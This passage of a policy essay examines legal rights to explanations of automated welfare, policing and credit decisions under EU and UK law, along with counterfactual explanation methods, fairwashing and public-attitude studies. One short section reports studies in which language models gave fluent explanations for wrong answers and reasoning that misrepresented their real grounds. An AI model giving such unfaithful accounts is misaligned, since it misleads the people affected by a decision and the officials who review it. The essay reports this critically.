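In its 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU protected people under suspicion differently, by limiting the kind of system the police may use. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking details to special units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for identifying terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that the term "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human review.

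They gave opacity as a further reason. If nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, staff cannot properly review the match and the passenger may lose an effective remedy in court. In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches.

Passengers need not see the criteria during the administrative stage, but they must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

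This is stricter than the approach in CK's case, where the company could keep its complex model as long as it explained the result simply. The passenger ruling depends partly on the word "pre-determined", which most welfare or policing laws don't contain, and it concerns systems that revise themselves. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze may fall outside the ban, as it may under the similar French limit, but it would be just as hard to interpret, and the concern about court remedies would still apply.

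### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right that does not depend on full automation. Under the AI Act's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used the system, such as a benefit agency, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the role the AI system played in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision. She must meet these conditions:

- the decision relied on the output of a high-risk AI system on the list in Annex III of the Act;
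- it had legal effects or affected her in a similarly significant way;
- she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A model that only picks files for inspection may not be covered, because choosing whom to check is none of those things. In policing, the list covers remote face recognition, the assessment of evidence, and estimates of whether someone will offend or reoffend. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on a person's profile or personality. The list also covers systems that help a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A score that predicts only missed court dates, like the one in Owen's checklist, does not clearly fit either the policing or the judicial category.

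The right has three exceptions. It doesn't cover critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. EU or national law can restrict it, which may weaken it most in policing. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence.

Explaining the system's role is a useful addition, because a claimant otherwise can't tell whether an official considered her pay slips or merely approved the flag. But Article 86 applies only to AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's guidelines exclude logistic regression, and rules written entirely by people are even further from the definition. The combined result is uneven:

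| How the decision is made | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula stops Marta's payment | Yes | Probably not |
| A fixed formula advises an official who really decides | No | Probably not |
| A neural network stops the payment | Yes | Only for what the GDPR leaves out |
| A neural network advises an official who really decides | No | Yes |
| A fixed checklist advises Owen's judge | No | Probably not |
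| A neural network predicts reoffending for Owen's judge | No | Probably, unless national law restricts it |

The people in the second and fifth rows have no European right to an explanation, although their scores would be the easiest to explain. Many of the disputed systems in welfare and criminal justice are of this type.

### Whether Article 86 is already in force

In July 2026 the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. The published text of the AI Act still gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, states that the delay for Annex III systems covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Other summaries often state only that the "high-risk obligations" moved from August 2026 to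 December 2, 2027, which readers could easily take to include Article 86.

The better reading is therefore that the right already applies. An agency could object that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in section 1 of Chapter III, which is delayed until December 2027, so no system will legally be high-risk before then. But Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to a list, and lawmakers could have named the article among the delayed provisions if they had wanted to postpone it. A court may have to decide.

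Even on the better reading, the right will be hard to use for now. The postponed part of the Act includes the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case, and the suppliers' duty to make their systems clear enough for users to interpret the output. Until those duties apply, an agency may owe Marta an explanation but not have to tell her that she can ask for one, and it may lack the information to answer her. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

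### The British rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Most fully automated decisions are now lawful without special permission, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. But Article 22C requires an organisation to give people information about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

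These safeguards apply only if a significant decision had "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so a token signature shouldn't be enough. But if an inspector read Marta's file for ten minutes and agreed with the score, the safeguards in Article 22C probably wouldn't apply to her. British benefit law lets claimants ask for written reasons for many decisions, but the reasons don't have to mention the score.

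The British test depends on what the official did, while the CJEU's depends on how much the score determined the outcome, so they can lead to different results. An official might honestly examine every file and still follow the score 98 times in 100, because she trusts it or has no other information. A claimant in the EU could argue that the score was the decision, whereas a British agency could respond that the official had examined each file.

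### Use of the rights and the burden on organisations

There seems to be no EU-wide count of how many people have asked for an explanation of an automated decision, how many received one, or how many then got the decision changed. The court cases are a poor guide because almost nobody sues over something as minor as a phone contract. Edwards and Veale observe that journalists and insiders make the most effective data requests, which suggests that ordinary claimants seldom use the right. But low use could also mean that agencies rarely make fully automated decisions or that people don't know they can ask.

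Critics argue that the rules hold back useful systems. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, supported a new law to settle what the 2023 SCHUFA ruling allows, but complained that the draft still did not provide legal certainty. It objected especially to an absolute ban on using address data in scores. Bitkom represents companies that would have to comply. The address ban also restricts what data they can use, which is a different burden from having to explain decisions. An address may improve a prediction, but it can also indicate ethnic origin or poverty, so Amsterdam's developers avoided postcodes.

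The objection to Article 22 itself is more serious. Because the CJEU treats it as a prohibition with exceptions, an agency that wanted to approve simple benefit claims automatically could need a new law first, even though hardly any claimants would demand an explanation for an approval. The British reform removes this obstacle and keeps a right to contest decisions, so the right can exist without the prohibition.

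Douglas thinks the European rights are feasible only for interpretable models, and would limit fully automated decisions to those models. He would not automate decisions at all when they depend on predicting what people will choose to do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Restricting automation to interpretable models would lose little accuracy where a checklist predicts as well as a complex model, as in the study of missed court dates, but more where the complex model predicts better. The EU's judges have not gone that far. They require an explanation that a person can understand, but have not decided how accurately it must reflect an opaque model.

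## Counterfactual explanations and whether they help people challenge decisions

The EU's highest court has suggested that an authority may sometimes meet its duty by telling a person what change in her data would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation eight years earlier. Shortly before that, Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR gives nobody a right to have an individual decision explained. The 2017 paper described a kind of explanation that organisations could provide anyway.

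"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" gives the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 a year but would have been accepted on £45,000. Such a statement is meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for next time. The paper proposes that organisations provide one for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even if the stakes are low or a human has the final say.

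A company can keep its code secret, since an official only needs to run the model on altered data to produce a counterfactual explanation. People also need little training to understand the explanation. Huang and Grote cite psychological research finding that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past might have gone differently.

### Calculating a counterfactual for a fraud score

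To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for the altered file *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the person's real file, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered file, and *y*′ is the output she wanted. The distance *d* measures how much the altered file differs from the real one, and λ sets the penalty for missing the wanted output. The computer starts with a low λ and raises it until the best file it finds gives a result close enough to *y*′. Software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights can also run this search, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the file instead.

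For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the median on factor *k*. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up the differences in this way also favours files in which only one or two facts change, which keeps the explanation short.

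Marta's formula gives 3 points for earnings that vary by more than 20 percent. Suppose her earnings varied by 24 percent, and the median absolute deviation is 8 percentage points for earnings and 1 for late forms. Let *f* be 1 if the payment stops and 0 if it continues, so *y*′ is 0.

| Altered file | *f*(*x*′) | Distance | Sum if λ = 0.2 | Sum if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
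| Earnings vary by 20 percent | 0 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One late form instead of two | 0 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both changes | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With λ at 0.2, the unchanged file has the lowest sum, so the computer raises λ. At 2, the file with steadier earnings has the lowest sum. The agency would write that Marta would have kept her payment if her earnings had varied by 20 percent instead of 24. That is true, but it would not draw her attention to the late form.

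If the programmer had not divided by the median deviations, the change in earnings would have counted as 4 and the change in forms as 1, so the letter would have mentioned the form. Neither measure is wrong, but dividing by the median deviation doesn't work for changes of address if most claimants have never moved. The median deviation is then zero, and the programmer has to invent a substitute. Wachter and colleagues, who suggest this measure, call it only a sensible first choice, to be adapted to each task.

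Their own trial shows how much the explanation depends on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then looked for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under a plain distance measure, the student would have had to be white and have a grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range, with almost the same exam score. When the measure was adjusted for how widely each factor varies, the student would still have had to be white, but with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

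### The choice among true counterfactuals

The law-school result is useful evidence because it shows that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one way of changing the result. Wachter and colleagues themselves think that statistics on many people are better for uncovering systematic bias.

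They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which the computer can find by starting its search from different random points. Marta would then have a better chance of reading about the late form. But the agency would still decide which ones to send and how many, and its interests differ from hers. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for the practice of an authority selecting the explanations that suit it, even if all of them are true.

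An agency can also omit the important counterfactual while trying to be helpful. Good advice about the future covers only things people can change, whereas a complaint about discrimination usually concerns sex, race or age. A program that searches only for useful advice will therefore never find the evidence for such a complaint. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant who would still have failed as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got an interview as a white man. Finding cases like hers requires testing combinations of factors, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from seven with three forbidden factors to 1,023 with ten.

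### Errors somewhere near the person

Freiesleben and colleagues make a more basic objection. Even an honestly chosen counterfactual, they argue, usually can't show that the decision about this person was wrong. They extend the argument to two other popular methods of after-the-fact explanation:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs many slightly altered versions of a person's file through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which factors push the prediction up or down for people like her.
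- Anchors looks for a set of conditions, such as "two late forms and uneven earnings", under which the model almost always makes the same decision about similar files.

People usually object to a decision because the explanation conflicts with a rule of thumb. They expect similar people to get similar results, or a higher income to improve an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the rule of thumb is right, the conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like the person's.

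Their counterexample, put in terms of loans, gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1 that is her true chance of repaying. The lender means to approve everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model doubles every number below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 therefore gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. She learns that at 0.26 she would have got an estimate of 0.52 and the loan. Such a small difference shouldn't change the decision. It does here because the model would wrongly approve an applicant at 0.26, whose true chance of repaying is only 26 percent, though it correctly refused the one at 0.20.

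The same model fails in the other direction above 0.5, where its estimate falls as the true chance rises. For an applicant whose true chance is 0.60, LIME would correctly show that better prospects lowered her estimate, which is absurd. Yet the model rightly approves her and everyone with a similar chance.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict of this kind in real credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. They had let the tree grow without limit, and it was right in 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. They also picked the refused applicant whose counterfactual was closest to the original application. The example shows that such conflicts occur, but it doesn't show that they are common in systems that authorities use.

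The argument is strongest against opaque models. If Marta has the full table of points, she can check her own total and doesn't need to infer anything from the formula's results for people like her.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade an authority by its own standards. They leave aside whether those standards are fair.

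Two neural networks with the same overall accuracy can disagree about an individual because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose Marta's agency trains 100 networks in the same way, and 60 flag her while 40 don't. If her data justify a flag, 40 networks are wrong about her; otherwise, 60 are. A network picked at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her, provided that her data are accurate and the agency has no reason to trust one network more than the others.

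This is a minimum, because the 60 networks that flag her could be the ones that are wrong. The split is also a weaker reason to reverse the decision than it looks, because networks disagree most about people close to the threshold, and any method has to draw a line somewhere. A 60–40 split seems a good reason for an official to read Marta's file before stopping her money, but it doesn't show that she should win. The test doesn't apply directly to a formula whose points officials set by hand, though someone could compare the results that other defensible point values would give.

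The second and most straightforward ground for a challenge is wrong data. Owen scored above the threshold on the bail checklist because it counted another man's missed court date. If he proves the error, the court can keep its decision only by doubting its own checklist. Freiesleben and colleagues would give people "what-if" access, which lets them run corrected values through the model to find out whether an error changes the result. The counterfactual "With no missed court date, you would have been released" proves nothing on its own, but combined with proof that the date belongs to another man, it shows that the error changed the decision.

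The third ground is a relevant fact that the model leaves out. Suppose Owen really did miss the court date, because he was in hospital. The checklist has no input for the reason, so his score is correct but still a poor guide to whether he will come back. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor with an additional fact makes no more mistakes on average than one without it. Judges are not ideal predictors, and some defendants' stories will mislead them. There is also no version of the checklist that includes hospital stays, so Owen has to persuade the judge how much his stay should count. Freiesleben and colleagues think authorities should be most willing to listen when a model predicts poorly, as reoffending scores do.

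All this is a greater burden on an authority than sending a counterfactual. The authority has to train extra models, read what people submit and risk exposing some of its methods. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an authority cannot support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions at all.

### Enough evidence for a review

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about a single counterfactual explanation, but they set a lower standard. The explanation only has to justify a review of the decision, and sometimes it can.

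Discrimination is the clearest case. Suppose a neural network uses claimants' sex, and Marta would have kept her payment if she were a man. That counterfactual is about her own decision, not a similar person's. She needn't prove that the flag was inaccurate, because her complaint is that the agency used a fact it should have ignored. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. But an agency can prevent claimants from testing for discrimination this way by removing sex from the inputs while keeping others that correlate with it. Amsterdam's Smart Check initially flagged people of some nationalities more than others, but nobody could have asked it for a counterfactual about nationality because nationality was not an input.

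A counterfactual can also show that a sound general pattern doesn't fit an individual. Huang and Grote imagine a man whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated him at low risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reasoning fails for him. To make this argument, though, he would need to know a good deal of medicine.

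Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are a poor tool for clerical errors. If a bank has recorded a woman's debts wrongly, the counterfactual it sends her may or may not mention them. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right. The same is true of Marta's late form.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put their own questions to the model, a limited number of times. The limit protects privacy, because someone with unlimited questions could copy the model or infer facts about other people. Since many people wouldn't know what to ask, a case worker would help, much as a doctor asks someone with a headache about habits they hadn't connected with it. Vredenburgh also wants claimants to have expert help. Huang and Grote admit that this removes much of the cost advantage of counterfactuals, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

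### A survey of 168 disputes

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 to find out whether explanations or access to evidence matter more in real disputes. The cases involve employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits, credit and online platforms.

He coded each challenger's access to evidence as full, partial or none. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs or aggregate patterns. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a favorable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with some access won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. Six of the eight losses with access were claims against online platforms, which a US law protects from liability.

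The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access won 34 of 36 cases when they had received a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 when they had received none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the victories. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may grant access more readily when a case looks strong, and challengers may drop a case if they find nothing wrong in the documents. His coding further ties access to the strength of the case, because he counted borderline cases as partial access if the challenger could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with good cases.

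He also coded everything himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he agreed with his earlier judgement on access in 94 percent of them, but he could have repeated the same misunderstandings. His appendix lists 14 finished cases without access instead of 11. It records the Dutch SyRI case as one with full access, although the state never showed the judges its model. It also lists *People v. Wakefield* as a victory with full access, although New York's highest court ruled that the defence had no right to the code.

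Moving those two cases changes the totals to 99 of 107 with access and 2 of 13 without, so the overall pattern holds. But SyRI is an important exception. The campaigners won partly because the state had kept the evidence secret, which shows that a court can sometimes protect people who lack access by ruling against whoever withheld it.

The result on explanations is the least secure, because it rests on four cases and leaves out everyone for whom an explanation worked well. If Marta gets a clear letter, points out the wrong date and has her payment back within a week, her case won't reach a court or regulator.

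### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes a right that people could use before suing. Within 30 days of a harmful decision, a person could ask to test the system with up to 50 altered versions of her file. She would see the score for each, how uncertain it was and how it ranked against other people's, but not the model's internal workings. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the system that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, there would be a legal presumption in her favour.

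A test would justify an appeal if a change that shouldn't matter reversed the result or moved the applicant's ranking by more than 15 percentage points, among other conditions. Stewart imagines a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scored 0.42 when she needed 0.60. When her graduation year is changed from 1991 to 2011, the application scores 0.71. She wouldn't win automatically, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

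This right fixes the main defect of counterfactuals because it lets the person affected choose the questions. Marta could ask what the decision would have been with one late form instead of two, learn that the second form changed the outcome, and then look for proof that she handed it in on time. The right helps less if she doesn't suspect a particular error, so Stewart proposes that regulators draw up standard sets of tests and pay for people to help.

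He answers the objection about gaming by arguing that nobody can map a complicated model with 50 queries. That doesn't hold for the simple formulas common in welfare. If a score is a weighted sum and every query returns the total, anyone can work out the weights with one more query than there are inputs, or five queries for Marta's formula. Allowing queries would amount to publishing the formula. Stewart makes an exception for fraud detection, where a licensed representative would run the tests, so Marta could not query the system herself.

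Stewart expects the cost to be modest, because Americans dispute their credit reports about 8 million times a year and handling each dispute costs $5 to $10. An organisation could still cheat by programming its system to behave differently during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. He proposes that regulators run unannounced checks and compare the test results with the system's ordinary decisions.

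### Fairwashing

Computer scientists call it fairwashing when someone uses an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. This is easiest when the explanation is a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Suppose a neural network flags 1,000 of 10,000 claimants, 500 of them because they live in a poor neighbourhood. The agency tries many short rules until it finds one that doesn't use neighbourhood but gives the same result as the network for 95 percent of claimants. It then publishes that rule as an explanation of the network. The other 5 percent could be exactly the 500 people the network flagged because of where they live.

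A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that an explanation is honest, and an auditor needs to look at who is in the remaining cases. With counterfactuals, the authority can mislead people without giving a false rule. It can tell those 500 people that one fewer late form would have prevented the flag, as long as that is true, and leave out the other change that would also have prevented it. This is harder to do when claimants choose the questions, and much harder when the model is readable.

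### Reasons written by language models

An agency could have a language model write the letter explaining its decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) reports research from the same year in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote coherent explanations even for wrong answers. In another 2023 study, language models gave step-by-step reasoning that systematically misrepresented the real reasons for their predictions. These findings are too old to give an error rate for current models, but they are still a reason not to treat a fluent, plausible explanation as evidence of how a system reached its result.

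The danger depends on what the language model does. If a fixed formula makes the decision and the language model only turns Marta's table of points into sentences, another program can check every number in the letter against the table. The model could still add a justification that no official adopted, for example that uneven earnings suggest undeclared work. If the language model itself decides whether to stop the payment, there is no table to check the letter against.

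Counterfactuals can partly test whether a stated reason is the real one. If the letter lists late forms as the reason, the agency can run the same file with every form on time. If the payment still stops, the late forms alone did not decide the result. They may still have counted, since Marta could have had two problems that were each enough to stop her payment. But a stated reason that doesn't change the result in any file would be very suspicious.

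### The case against explaining machine decisions

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think the difficulty goes deeper than unreliable methods. They identify four purposes for which the law makes decision-makers give reasons:

- improving the decision, because someone who must justify it thinks more carefully;
- helping the person affected to exercise her right to challenge it;
- respecting both people as capable of reasoning;
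- strengthening the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions that come with reasons.

They argue that explanations of machine decisions serve only the last of these well. A judge who has to write an opinion may change her mind while writing it, but a model makes the same prediction whether or not it produces an explanation. Most explanation methods give ordinary people little they can use to challenge a decision. The explanations can still persuade people. In one experiment they cite, people were more willing to follow a computer's request if it came with an empty justification. A person may therefore accept a wrong decision that she would have questioned without an explanation.

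Part of this argument assumes that the model makes the decision, but officials set Marta's points. If they know that every letter will list "uneven earnings: 3 points", they have some reason to make sure they can defend the 3 points. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that a duty to explain might influence designers in this way, but expect the effect to be small. Nobody seems to have measured it. On the second purpose, their criticism is strong against LIME-style explanations of neural networks but weak against a table of points, which Marta can check by hand. They also concede that they offer no alternative.

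Edwards and Veale draw a similar worry from the history of privacy law. Consent once seemed to protect people's data online, but it became a formality. People accept policies that they don't read and can't negotiate, and companies then cite their consent. Their term "transparency fallacy" describes the risk that explanations become a similar formality. An agency could send a counterfactual with every refusal, satisfy the law, and go on making the same mistakes. A claimant couldn't tell from her own letter, for example, that the formula wrongly flags honest claimants with uneven earnings far more often than others. Many people would have to pool their letters to find that out, and Edwards and Veale doubt that claimants who already carry the burden of complaining can also organise this.

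Huang and Grote reply that the alternatives also have drawbacks. If independent experts test the models and nobody explains individual decisions, the person affected has no part in correcting a decision about her own life.

Edwards and Veale put more weight on fixing systems before anyone uses them, since an explanation often comes too late. Marta reads hers after the agency has stopped her rent money. If the agency assessed the system before using it and decided to keep paying people until an inspector had checked their files, all 800 wrongly flagged claimants would benefit, including those who never open the letter.

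## What the public and affected people say they want

Most of the debate about what a claimant or defendant needs to know has taken place among philosophers, judges and computer scientists. Some researchers have asked members of the public, and a few have asked people who live on benefits or have been in prison. The answers depend heavily on the setting and on how the researchers ask.

### The citizens' juries

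In a citizens' jury, ordinary people spend several days hearing expert witnesses and then give their views on a policy question. The Information Commissioner's Office and a health research centre in Manchester commissioned two juries in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The jurors roughly matched the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and how comfortable they were with automated decisions. Each received £500 for the five days.

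According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), jurors heard one witness argue for accuracy and another for explanations. They then chose between three imaginary systems in each of four situations. System A was right 75 percent of the time, and people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was right 85 percent of the time and could show which facts mattered, but not how. System C was right 95 percent of the time but gave no explanation. In the criminal justice scenario, a police force used the system to pick offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

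| Votes (36 jurors) | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplant matching | Job shortlisting | Rehabilitation instead of prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

If the police assessed 1,000 offenders, System A would make 250 mistakes, System B 150 and System C 50. Twenty-eight of the 36 jurors chose System A or B, accepting at least 100 more mistakes than System C would make in return for some explanation. In the medical scenarios, hardly anyone would accept that trade-off.

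The jurors thought a stroke patient could do little with an explanation and needed the right treatment quickly, though they did not think a stroke mattered less than a prosecution. One group said of transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". They thought an explanation could show an offender what to work on and help a job applicant improve the next application. Jurors also expected more bias in police and recruitment data than in medical data, and wanted people to be able to find it and challenge the result. Some doubted that a computer could judge anyone's potential to reoffend. The minority who chose System C for the police mentioned the risk to the public and the prejudices of individual officers.

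Most jurors cared less about explanations where a human decision-maker would not normally give one, and only one thought an AI system should explain itself in such a case. No juror wanted explanations in every setting, and several pointed out that omitting them would save money and staff time. At a later meeting with the ICO, senior managers suggested that organisations sometimes blame technical difficulty for a lack of explanations when the real obstacle is cost.

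### How much weight the votes can bear

The two juries had only 36 members in total, and the members of each jury talked to each other for a week, so their votes are closer to two independent opinions than to 36. On job shortlisting, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. The votes on the other scenarios were similar in both cities.

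The organisers also assumed that explainable systems are less accurate, although they knew that some experts disagreed. System B was a random forest, and jurors were told that it was ten percentage points more accurate than the readable system. But in the study of missed court dates, a two-line checklist did as well as a random forest. And no one has come close to System C's 95 percent accuracy when predicting reoffending in a population where about half reoffend. Some jurors who voted for System A may not have believed that figure, and so may not have thought they were giving up much accuracy.

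The choice of witnesses may have widened the differences in jurors' views between settings. A patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke about the medical scenarios, while recruitment staff and criminal justice experts spoke about the others. No offender told the jurors what it was like to receive a decision without reasons, and none of the scenarios concerned welfare.

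### A survey that favoured accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people across seven studies. When asked only how important it was that people could understand an AI system, representative samples from the United States and Britain gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5 across a range of uses. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher when the stakes were high than when they were low, and about 0.6 points higher for decisions about scarce resources than for other decisions. In an earlier sample of 170 Americans, at least three-quarters gave the top rating to explanations in parole reviews.

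Those 170 people also rated explanations as about equally important whether the system made the decision or only advised the person who did. European data protection law treats these cases very differently, because its right to an explanation depends on whether the decision is automated.

People's answers changed when they had to weigh explanation against accuracy. Participants moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, the average answer was on the accuracy side, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint (the standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread). The preference for accuracy was slightly stronger when stakes were high or resources scarce, but these effects were even smaller, at 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations.

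The survey and the juries conflict less than their headline findings suggest. The survey's slider questions covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, but not parole or prosecution. Only hiring was also put to the juries. Jurors who chose a full explanation still got a system that was right three times in four, while the far end of the slider offered one that was "not at all accurate", which few people would reasonably want. Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

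Deliberation probably mattered too, since the jurors spent days hearing what an explanation might be for, while survey participants read a short definition. The jurors' informed opinions may be a better guide to policy, but they also depend more on what the witnesses chose to tell them. Neither study supports a universal duty to explain regardless of how much accuracy is lost. The jurors' views give some support for a stricter duty in criminal justice than in medicine. This is close to the conclusion of van der Veer and colleagues, who want separate rules for each field.

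### Reasons, code and trust

Governments often hope explanations will make people trust automated decisions. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how trust changes when the algorithm is made accessible, for example by publishing its code, and when the decision is explained. Participants read about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations affected trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. But the effects were inconsistent across the two situations, so the study provides limited evidence about welfare fraud.

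*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the research. FORRT's public replication record, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, lists the outcome as mixed. Explanations raised trust again, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too. The finding about access fits the campaigns for source code in Spain and France, where many people might be reassured that someone could read the code, even if few would ever read it themselves.

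In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, and found that explaining a recommendation in any form increased trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort a government makes, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a vague explanation could increase trust as much as a precise one and take less work to write.

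### Explanation styles and perceived justice

Trust in an institution is different from thinking that a particular decision was fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain about invented refusals, such as a loan or a cheaper insurance premium. They compared four kinds of explanation:

- how strongly each fact counted for or against the person;
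- how much each fact would have to change to alter the result, which is a counterfactual explanation;
- a similar person from the past and what happened to them;
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

The first online experiment divided 325 participants into five groups. Four groups each saw one kind of explanation, and the fifth saw none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair participants thought the decisions were. It made more difference when another 65 people saw all four explanations of the same refusal. They rated the comparison with a similar person lowest, and the gap was largest between it and the counterfactual explanation. The reported statistics imply that the kind of explanation accounted for roughly 4 to 8 percent of the variation in their answers. The first experiment is closer to a benefit claimant's situation, because a claimant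 normally gets one letter from one agency.

Some of the 19 people interviewed objected to statistical judgement itself, however well someone explained it. One complained that a refusal was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Others accepted a refusal more readily when they learned what the person could have done differently. One man approved of rejecting a loan applicant as long as the lender told the applicant that a higher income or a smaller loan request would have led to approval.

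That reaction is reasonable if the refusal was correct, but if the lender had recorded the income wrongly, the same advice would have made a mistake look fair. Binns and colleagues did not test this, because the participants had no hidden errors to find and nothing of their own at stake.

### Job-seekers and Austria's employability score

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a public system closer to Marta's. Austria's employment agency planned to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. It would estimate those chances with logistic regression, the method behind the French benefit score, using facts such as age, sex, education, citizenship and, for women only, caring duties. People with medium chances would get the usual training and support, while those with low chances would go to a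 separate service. The agency tried the system briefly in 2018 but never put it into regular use.

Thirty people, including five job-seekers and five employment-service staff, learned how the system worked from a text, an interactive web page or a conversation with a researcher. They then explained in their own words how it would treat fictional job-seekers and said whether they thought that was fair. All could give some opinion on fairness, but the quality of those opinions varied. A car mechanic who had read the text admitted that he did not understand the conversion into a score, but still called one classification fair because it matched his own opinion.

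People who read the text had the most trouble. The mechanic said he would rather have someone explain it to him, so that he could ask questions until he understood. People in the conversation group also talked more about their own lives and expressed more sympathy for the job-seekers. But each group had only about ten people, so these differences may have come from who was in each group. At least three people in the conversation group were looking for work, compared with none in the text group, and people looking for work tended to respond more personally anyway.

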